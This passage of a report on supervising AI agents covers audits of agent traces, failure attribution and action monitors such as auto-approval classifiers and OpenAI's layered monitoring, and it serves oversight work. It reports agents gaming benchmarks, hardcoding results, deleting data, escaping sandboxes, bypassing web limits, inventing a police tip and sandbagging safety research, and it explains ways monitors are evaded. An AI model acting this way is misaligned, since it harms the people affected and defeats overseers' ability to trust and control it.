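| After that | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives two conditions Nolla must meet to move to a lighter stage of review: the AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss a single "hard stop". A hard stop is a fixed reason to block a prescription or refer the patient to a physician, such as pregnancy or severe acne. After a critical failure or severe adverse event, the company must notify regulators within 24 hours and return to physician review of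 every case.

This is close to how the insurer would treat a new examiner, but agreement with physicians is an imperfect test. If physicians in this pilot agreed with one another only 91% of the time, an AI as good as a physician would have only about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. An AI could also pass by making the same mistakes as the physicians.

A requirement of zero missed hard stops may be less strict than it sounds. Suppose 20 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, and the AI catches all 20. The true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. More patients would reduce that uncertainty, as would tests with invented patients, which put no one at risk. Nolla did test before starting, and its chief medical adviser mentions more than 10,000 cases in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe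 acne treatments*. The staged review therefore supplements testing.

The last stage removes the main benefit of approval, which is stopping a bad prescription before the patient uses it. Nolla's chief executive defends this by saying that the side effects of acne creams are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine alone and doubts it can meet the high standards that should apply. Even if the pilot succeeds, it won't justify the same schedule for the insurer, because a wrongly refused operation can do lasting harm.

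Utah also makes a person answerable for each prescription. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record, even when the AI has sent the prescription on its own, and the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself. How well this will work after a serious mistake is uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said of the Doctronic pilot in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

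### The duty of human oversight in the EU

Utah negotiates its reviews with each company, whereas the EU's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must also ensure that these overseers are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

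Companies don't have to meet this duty yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

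The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so a company could rely partly on monitoring if that gives its staff effective control. It's also unclear whether the duty would cover the insurer's workflow, because Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but deciding whether to pay for a back scan is neither. Systems already in use before the relevant date will be exempt from the new requirements unless their design later changes significantly. The insurer would have to work out whether a new model or a rewritten prompt for step 9 counts as such a change.

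## Process audits: what reading the record of finished runs finds

A doctor who reviews refusals before step 12 may see only the letter. A process audit covers the whole trace. This takes longer per run, so auditors usually read a sample, and they read it after the letters have gone out.

### Auditing one approval

An audit needs complete traces. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and distinguishes five kinds of information a log can hold: the state of the agents, the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time and cost, any reasoning the model wrote out, and the permissions in force. If the insurer's log recorded only that a database call took place at 10:14, an auditor couldn't tell what the database returned.

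The insurer also has to write its procedure as statements that someone can check, such as "No approval goes out without a positive coverage result for the treatment date." An instruction like "Assess coverage carefully" is too vague to check.

Suppose the auditor picks a run that approved a back scan. The policy covered the scan and the patient needed it, so the decision was right and passes an outcome check. The auditor then compares the trace with the procedure.

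| Procedure | Trace | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the policy | The request and the matching record | Followed |
| Confirm coverage on the treatment date | A request that timed out, with no result | Skipped |
| Support each medical criterion with a passage from the file | A relevant passage for every criterion | Followed |
| Read the clinic's letter, then the physiotherapist's notes | The agent read the notes first | Different order, no harm |
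| Send a letter that matches the recorded decision | Both say "approved" | Followed |

The policy database had been slow to respond, and the harness continued with the coverage field empty. Step 11 didn't catch this because it checks only the letter.

Next, the auditor classifies each deviation by cause and seriousness. The skipped check is a harness bug, and it is serious because the next patient's policy may have expired. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays advice to read at least 100 traces, note the first thing that went wrong in each, group the notes into five to ten themes and start with the most frequent. But the insurer shouldn't rank by frequency alone, because a rare fault that causes necessary operations to be refused matters more than a common one that makes letters too long.

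The last step is to turn the finding into a rule and a regression test. The rule stops step 12 from sending an approval if the trace has no positive coverage result. The test makes a mock database time out and checks that the run stops. The insurer can also search its stored traces for other approvals with an empty coverage field and recheck those decisions. Wu's daily audit also improved through checks added after incidents.

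### How many runs to read

The arithmetic of repeated test runs also applies to audit samples. Fifty random runs have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one case of a fault that affects 2% of runs, but only a 5% chance for a fault that affects 0.1%. A 95% chance requires 149 runs for the first fault and 2,995 for the second. If the auditor recognises the first fault in only 60% of the runs where it occurs, the chance of finding it in fifty runs falls from 64% to 45%.

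Choosing some runs by risk makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose the agent skips the coverage check in 0.1% of all runs, but only when the database times out, which happens in 1% of runs. One in ten runs with a time-out then has the fault, so a sample of 50 such runs would include at least one case 99.5% of the time. Other runs worth adding are those with unusually many steps, a late change of treatment date or a very expensive procedure.

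The insurer still needs the random sample, because it can select by risk only for problems somebody already suspects. It should also report the two groups separately, since including the risky runs would make the overall fault rate look too high. *Agent Testing & Evaluations*, an undated practice guide, recommends evaluating all failures, 10–20% of successes and every category of edge case. The approved scan would have counted as a success. For an insurer with 1,000 requests a week, 10% of successes is close to 100 traces, or about 17 hours of reading at ten minutes each.

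### What traces revealed behind the scores

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs from four of them. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents found the published answers instead of doing the research. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents booking flights sometimes paid with the wrong credit card.

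Reading the logs also revealed a mistake in the evaluation itself. One customer-service agent that came with its benchmark had real test cases among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results, but they had already paid for the runs. They checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, so they could estimate how often the flags were right but not how many cases the search missed.

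Traces can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and on which more capable agents did relatively badly, then read the traces. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or grading was wrong.

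Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so most of the failures in the original score were due to the benchmark's mistakes. If the insurer's agent keeps failing on one old file, the auditor should check the answer key before anyone rewrites the prompt.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined 13 valid tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but customers got GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often. An insurer whose clinics dispute refusals would want to know this before choosing a model.

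The most serious findings come from runs that achieved their goal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports 65 unsafe actions in a safety audit of about 2,500 runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The count of 65 is uncertain because language models made the final judgements and differed most on these rare cases.

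### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

Checking every trace against a long procedure is slow, so Microsoft researchers built AgentPex to do it. The tool, described in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), works in three stages.

1. It converts the trace into a standard format containing the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all messages in order.
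2. A language model extracts checkable rules from the instructions and tool descriptions, such as "verify identity before changing an account". It also predicts the plan and final state that the user's request should lead to.
3. LLM judges compare the trace with each set of rules and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any critical check.

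The last condition keeps good results on minor rules from hiding a serious breach. Checking one trace took 139 seconds and cost about two cents, so the insurer could check 1,000 runs a week for around $20 if its traces were about as long.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 customer-service runs. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Rabanser and colleagues reported success and rule breaches separately, so their work doesn't show how many successful runs broke rules.

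However, much of the 83% is probably harmless. The model's most common breach was to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, which it did in 128 of 140 runs. Another model, o4-mini, had a similar overall score but changed accounts without the required identity check seven times, so a manager who looked only at the number of breaches would worry about the wrong model.

It can be hard to decide what counts as a breach. In one example, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right ones but didn't look them up again to confirm. AgentPex marked this as a deviation because the plan it had predicted included the lookup, although the airline's instructions had no explicit rule requiring it. Sharma and colleagues defend the lookup because a tool call can fail without an error message. An auditor could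 reasonably agree, but the airline should then add the lookup to its written procedure.

There is little evidence on AgentPex's accuracy. People checked 13 reported breaches and found all of them genuine, but with so few cases, the share of false reports could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). They checked only two runs that AgentPex had found compliant, so the rate of missed breaches is unknown. AgentPex also can't replace outcome checks. In one test, low scores on its rules for the agent's messages flagged only 48% of the runs that had failed their task.

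### Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a run fails, the auditor needs to find where the trouble started. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for measuring how well software can do this. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is a less strict test, because one agent may act many times in a run.

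Later methods do better. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapts an ordinary debugging technique that looks for actions more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns the trace into a graph of steps and has a language model check it for ten kinds of failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on the words in each step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six large models as judges, without special training, on runs in which people had marked the first mistake.

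| Method | Failed runs | Errors | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the 2025 study | Who&When | Natural | 14.2% |
| *Who is Introducing the Failure?* | Who&When | Natural | 29.4% |
| Bi and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Who&When | Natural | 33% |
| Best of six large models | Software engineering | Natural | 26.8% |
| Best of six large models | Computer use | Natural | 32.3% |
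| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | CatchBench, 126 runs from Who&When | Natural | 37.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro | Injected | 90.9% |

The 90.9% is for errors that researchers had deliberately put into the runs, and a method can sometimes find such errors without understanding what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined one agent system in Who&When Pro whose written reasoning stopped after the injected error. Always choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, without reading the reasoning. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that looked at one step at a time scored 66% on injected errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural errors, compared with GPT-4.1's 55%. The insurer should ignore accuracy figures for injected errors unless the method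 also works on real failures.

Finding the exact step is also a strict test. Bi and colleagues point out that a run may go wrong at one step, show the mistake at a later one and become certain to fail at another, and that annotators and software may choose different steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. A shortlist may be good enough for an auditor. On the 126 CatchBench runs, which average about nine steps, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' classifier rated most suspicious included the marked one 78% of the time.

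Judging whether a run went wrong at all is easier, but false alarms are a problem. On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. If the insurer had 50 faulty runs in 1,000 and these rates carried over, the model would flag 41 faulty runs and about 520 sound ones. An auditor reading the flagged runs would find a fault in about one in 14, compared with one in 20 in a random sample. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed about two thirds of the failures.

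High agreement with people can hide this weakness, because most steps are fine. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested fixed rules for spotting faulty tool calls. The rules agreed with a person in 24 of 27 cases but caught only three of the six problems. Before relying on any automatic auditor, the insurer should have people read a sample of the runs the auditor passed as well as those it flagged.

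### Can an auditor trust the agent's explanation?

Many traces include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, but that reasoning may not be why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time on average.

This matters for automatic audits because LLM judges rely heavily on that reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the traces, the scores of three judges fell by 42 to 46 percentage points, from 56–59%. Some of that drop is expected because a mistaken belief may appear only in the reasoning. But a judge that depends on the agent's own account could also accept a plausible excuse.

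The objection is weaker for findings based on the agent's actions. If the trace contains no coverage result, the check didn't succeed, even if the agent wrote that it did. The auditor can use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look, then confirm each finding from tool calls and their results. For the "early March" letter, the trace can show that the agent read the letter and recorded "six weeks completed". Even if the trace doesn't show why the agent misread the date, the insurer can correct the entry and change the instructions.

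### Valid alternatives and late discovery

An audit against a rigid procedure can count good work as a failure. The agent that read the physiotherapist's notes before the clinic's letter did nothing wrong, and an examiner might do the same. Sharma and colleagues suggest separating mandatory rules from advice. Confirming coverage before approval would be mandatory, while the reading order would be advice that an auditor mentions only if ignoring it led to a mistake. The annotators in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also allowed for different routes. They counted a step as wrong only if it was a mistake on the evidence available at the time and led away from every path that could still solve the task.

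The objection that audits come too late is harder to answer. If the insurer reads a random 5% of its runs, each faulty run has a one in 20 chance of being in the sample. The first faulty run the auditor reads will therefore be, on average, the 20th to occur, though a rare fault will take longer to reach that number. The insurer could accept 20 approvals with a missing coverage check, because it can recheck them and recover any money it paid by mistake. But 20 wrongly refused operations or 20 deleted databases would be unacceptable, so refusals and deletions need a check before the agent acts.

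### Record-keeping duties

The insurer can recheck old decisions only if it has kept the traces. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and the organisations that use the systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties follow the same postponed timetable as the human oversight requirements, and it is equally unclear whether they would cover the insurer's workflow.

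The Act sets out what the logs are for, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. A company's log might comply yet leave out the full prompts and tool results an auditor would want. Six months may also be too short if a patient appeals late or a rare fault takes a year to appear.

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule already requires health insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. A log of who opened which document could show that the agent never opened the physiotherapist's notes. The insurer would also need the agent's inputs and outputs to find out that it misread the date in the clinic's letter.

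## Monitoring of agent actions: methods and operating records

Refusals and deletions need a check before they take effect, but people can't approve everything an agent does. Action monitors automate some of this checking during the run.

### Four kinds of monitor

Monitors differ mainly in the information they use.

| Monitor | What it examines | Example at the insurer | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
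| Fixed rule | The tool and the values the agent wants to pass to it | An approval is about to go out without a positive coverage result | Block the action |
| Classifier | The user's request and the agent's actions, which a language model judges | The agent tries to send a clinic the patient's whole file when the clinic asked for one page | Block the action or ask a person |
| Alarm on repetition or cost | Counts of calls and denials, time and money | The agent has searched the same file 40 times | Pause the run and ask a person |
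| State check | The outside system itself | The database records an approval but the letter is a refusal | Hold the letter, or correct the record |

A fixed rule is fast and always gives the same result, but it covers only the routes its author thought of. If the insurer blocks refusals in the letter tool but the agent can also send ordinary email, the agent can still send a refusal that way. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes like these in 152 of the 157 open-source projects they studied, and the projects didn't always enforce a control equally on every route.

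Users can also weaken approval rules by adding broad exceptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this one exception lets an agent get around most of the other rules.

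A classifier can handle actions that nobody listed in advance, but its decisions depend on its input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier. However, it also removes useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up.

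OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. This lets the reviewer check where the job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Alarms on repetition and cost don't require judging any single action. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The insurer could limit spending in the same way. If a normal file costs 40 cents to process, a file that has cost $5 is worth checking. Such limits stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, but they can't prevent damage from a single command, such as the one that destroyed PocketOS's database.

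State checks compare the agent's plan with the system it is about to change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples. Before the agent runs a command that could discard recent work, the classifier receives a list of uncommitted changes. Before the agent uploads code, the monitor checks whether the destination is public or private, because a routine upload and a leak can use the same command and a rule based only on the command's wording can't distinguish them.

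### What happens after an alarm

The mildest response is to log the action and let the run continue. This suits mistakes that are easy to correct, and it gives auditors a list of runs to review first. A warning can go to a person or to the agent. When a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, Claude Code adds a warning to the agent's context along with the text.

A run can continue after a monitor blocks an action. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative without human help after more than half of the denials. Because an agent might also try to get around a denial, Codex receives the reason for it and an instruction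 not to pursue the same result by other means.

An action can be undone only if somebody has prepared for it, as Railway did by delaying deletions for 48 hours. The insurer could hold every letter in an outbox for a day so that staff could withdraw it after a late alarm. This would also delay every correct decision by a day.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *a* the share of harmless actions that set it off. The share of alarms that are real is then:

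*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and gives false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A million actions include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 95, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

If the insurer's agent takes 20 actions on each of 1,000 weekly requests, this monitor will raise about 200 alarms a week, and about two of them will be real. Checking them at five minutes each takes 17 hours. Much of the work the monitor was meant to save goes back to people, who tend to be bad at finding a rare problem among many false alarms. A higher catch rate would hardly help, since even if the monitor caught every problem, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to 8.7%.

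A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful model re-examines every alarm, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. Of the alarms from a million actions, about 90 real and 500 false ones remain, so 15% are real. The insurer's staff would get about 12 alarms a week instead of 200. The slower model adds little cost because it examines only about 1% of actions. But the overall catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, and the second check can't catch harmful actions that raised no alarm.

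When OpenAI built a model to review its programmers' code, it similarly accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a checker that is slow or noisy.

### Automatic approval of coding agents' actions

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, uses this kind of double check. Fixed rules allow read-only actions and edits inside the project's folder. A classifier checks all other actions, first with a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again and generates written reasoning before the decision. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

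| | False alarms on real actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 900 would be real with the filter alone, and about one in 50 with the second look. A person reviewing every alarm would still have to read many false ones, so auto mode returns each denial to the agent, which usually finds another way after one retry. Auto mode alerts the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

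The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

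Codex's Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. The sample doesn't measure how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents overstepped their task.

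Whether automatic approval is safer than human approval depends on how carefully the person reads each prompt. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who each worked through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

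This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but the testers had little at stake because they were working in an environment built for the study. A doctor who has to answer for a refusal may read more carefully. People may also pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and only 3% of its permission requests, though plans may be wrong more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

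Records of real use also favour auto mode. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These records are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

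A stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gave much worse results. It ran auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 on 128 variations of four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%). The reported rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, so improving the classifier alone would not have stopped them. The scenarios deliberately varied how specific the request was and how much damage was possible, so 81% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The gap between 17% and 81% shows how much the result depends on the choice of cases.

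The version that Anthropic described in August is stronger. On artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, changes to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions failed to hijack any of three Claude models in auto mode, in 720 attempts on each. That result is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it.

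### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Automatic approval deals with one action at a time, but OpenAI also monitors longer stretches of its agents' work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) extends this monitoring to all internal uses where a model has tools. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) divides the monitoring system into four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they work.

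1. Small classifiers examine patterns in the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of what they pass, to find out what they miss. Internal Codex traffic skips this layer and goes straight to the next one.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. For Codex, it does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work.
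3. If the review finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, including internal Codex use, a further investigation compares the conversation with network logs and other system records, then determines whether to alert a person. When paging is switched on, urgent security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

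The comparison with network logs is a state check, and it can reveal a connection that doesn't appear in the conversation. But reviewing Codex at the end of a turn only covers actions that have already happened, so a database deleted in nine seconds would be gone before anyone got the alert.

The system is better suited to problems that develop over hours. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI later replayed the record of the incident, the new system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. A replay of a known incident is an easy test, but the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* also reports a live case from September, in which a model reached the internet from an environment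 that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

An alert is of little use unless somebody can stop the job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's central service for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the model's output for that job ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request. Because the check runs in this software, stopping a job doesn't depend on each researcher's own code.

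Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) put the extra computing at about 20% of what the monitored models use.

### A false police tip

Anthropic's experience shows how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed. On 9 October 2026 the company reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one model that found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. Other models used link-shortening services to get around length limits on their web tools, so the fixed rule did not stop them.

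On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip through the page's form, inventing a sighting of a person near a street the page mentioned. The police system marked the tip as spam and didn't pass it on. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

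The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A monitor that enforced only those instructions would have allowed the tip, another example of a requirement gap. In OpenAI's September case, by contrast, any connection from the isolated environment to the internet was a breach, so the monitors could check for a specific event.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and updating its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the updated tools blocked all the reported cases in testing. As with the checks that Wu added after each incident, blocking known cases is weak evidence that the tools will block new ones.

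### NIST's work on monitoring

Official guidance on monitoring is at an early stage. NIST calls monitoring after deployment a crucial practice because AI systems vary and can behave unpredictably. In 2025 it held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) groups the results into gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* lists missing standards, poor data sharing and limited visibility into infrastructure among the barriers. For instance, an insurer that rents its model may be unable to see when the provider changes it.

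The NIST report proposes six categories of monitoring, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operational, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Action monitors cover only part of this. The insurer would also want to know whether its decisions are medically right and whether its doctors still read what they approve, which a list of tool calls can't show.

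### Poor work made of permitted actions

None of the four kinds of monitor would catch one of the insurer's most likely errors. Suppose the agent opens the "early March" letter, records six completed weeks of physiotherapy and approves the scan. Reading a file, writing a summary and sending a letter are part of its job, so no fixed rule forbids them. A classifier that is given only the request and the tool calls has no evidence of a problem, the run costs the usual amount, and the approval letter matches the database. To find the mistake, a monitor would have to make the same judgement on which the insurer's own reviewers disagreed.

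Coding agents can also do poor work without breaking a rule. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't examine its actions. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

Totals can reveal some poor work that looks normal when each action is checked separately. If the insurer usually refuses 120 of its 1,000 weekly requests, chance alone will make the number vary between about 100 and 140 in most weeks. A week with 170 refusals would justify having a doctor read a sample of the letters. But the total can't show which refusals are wrong, and it won't reveal an error that the agent has made at the same rate since its first week.
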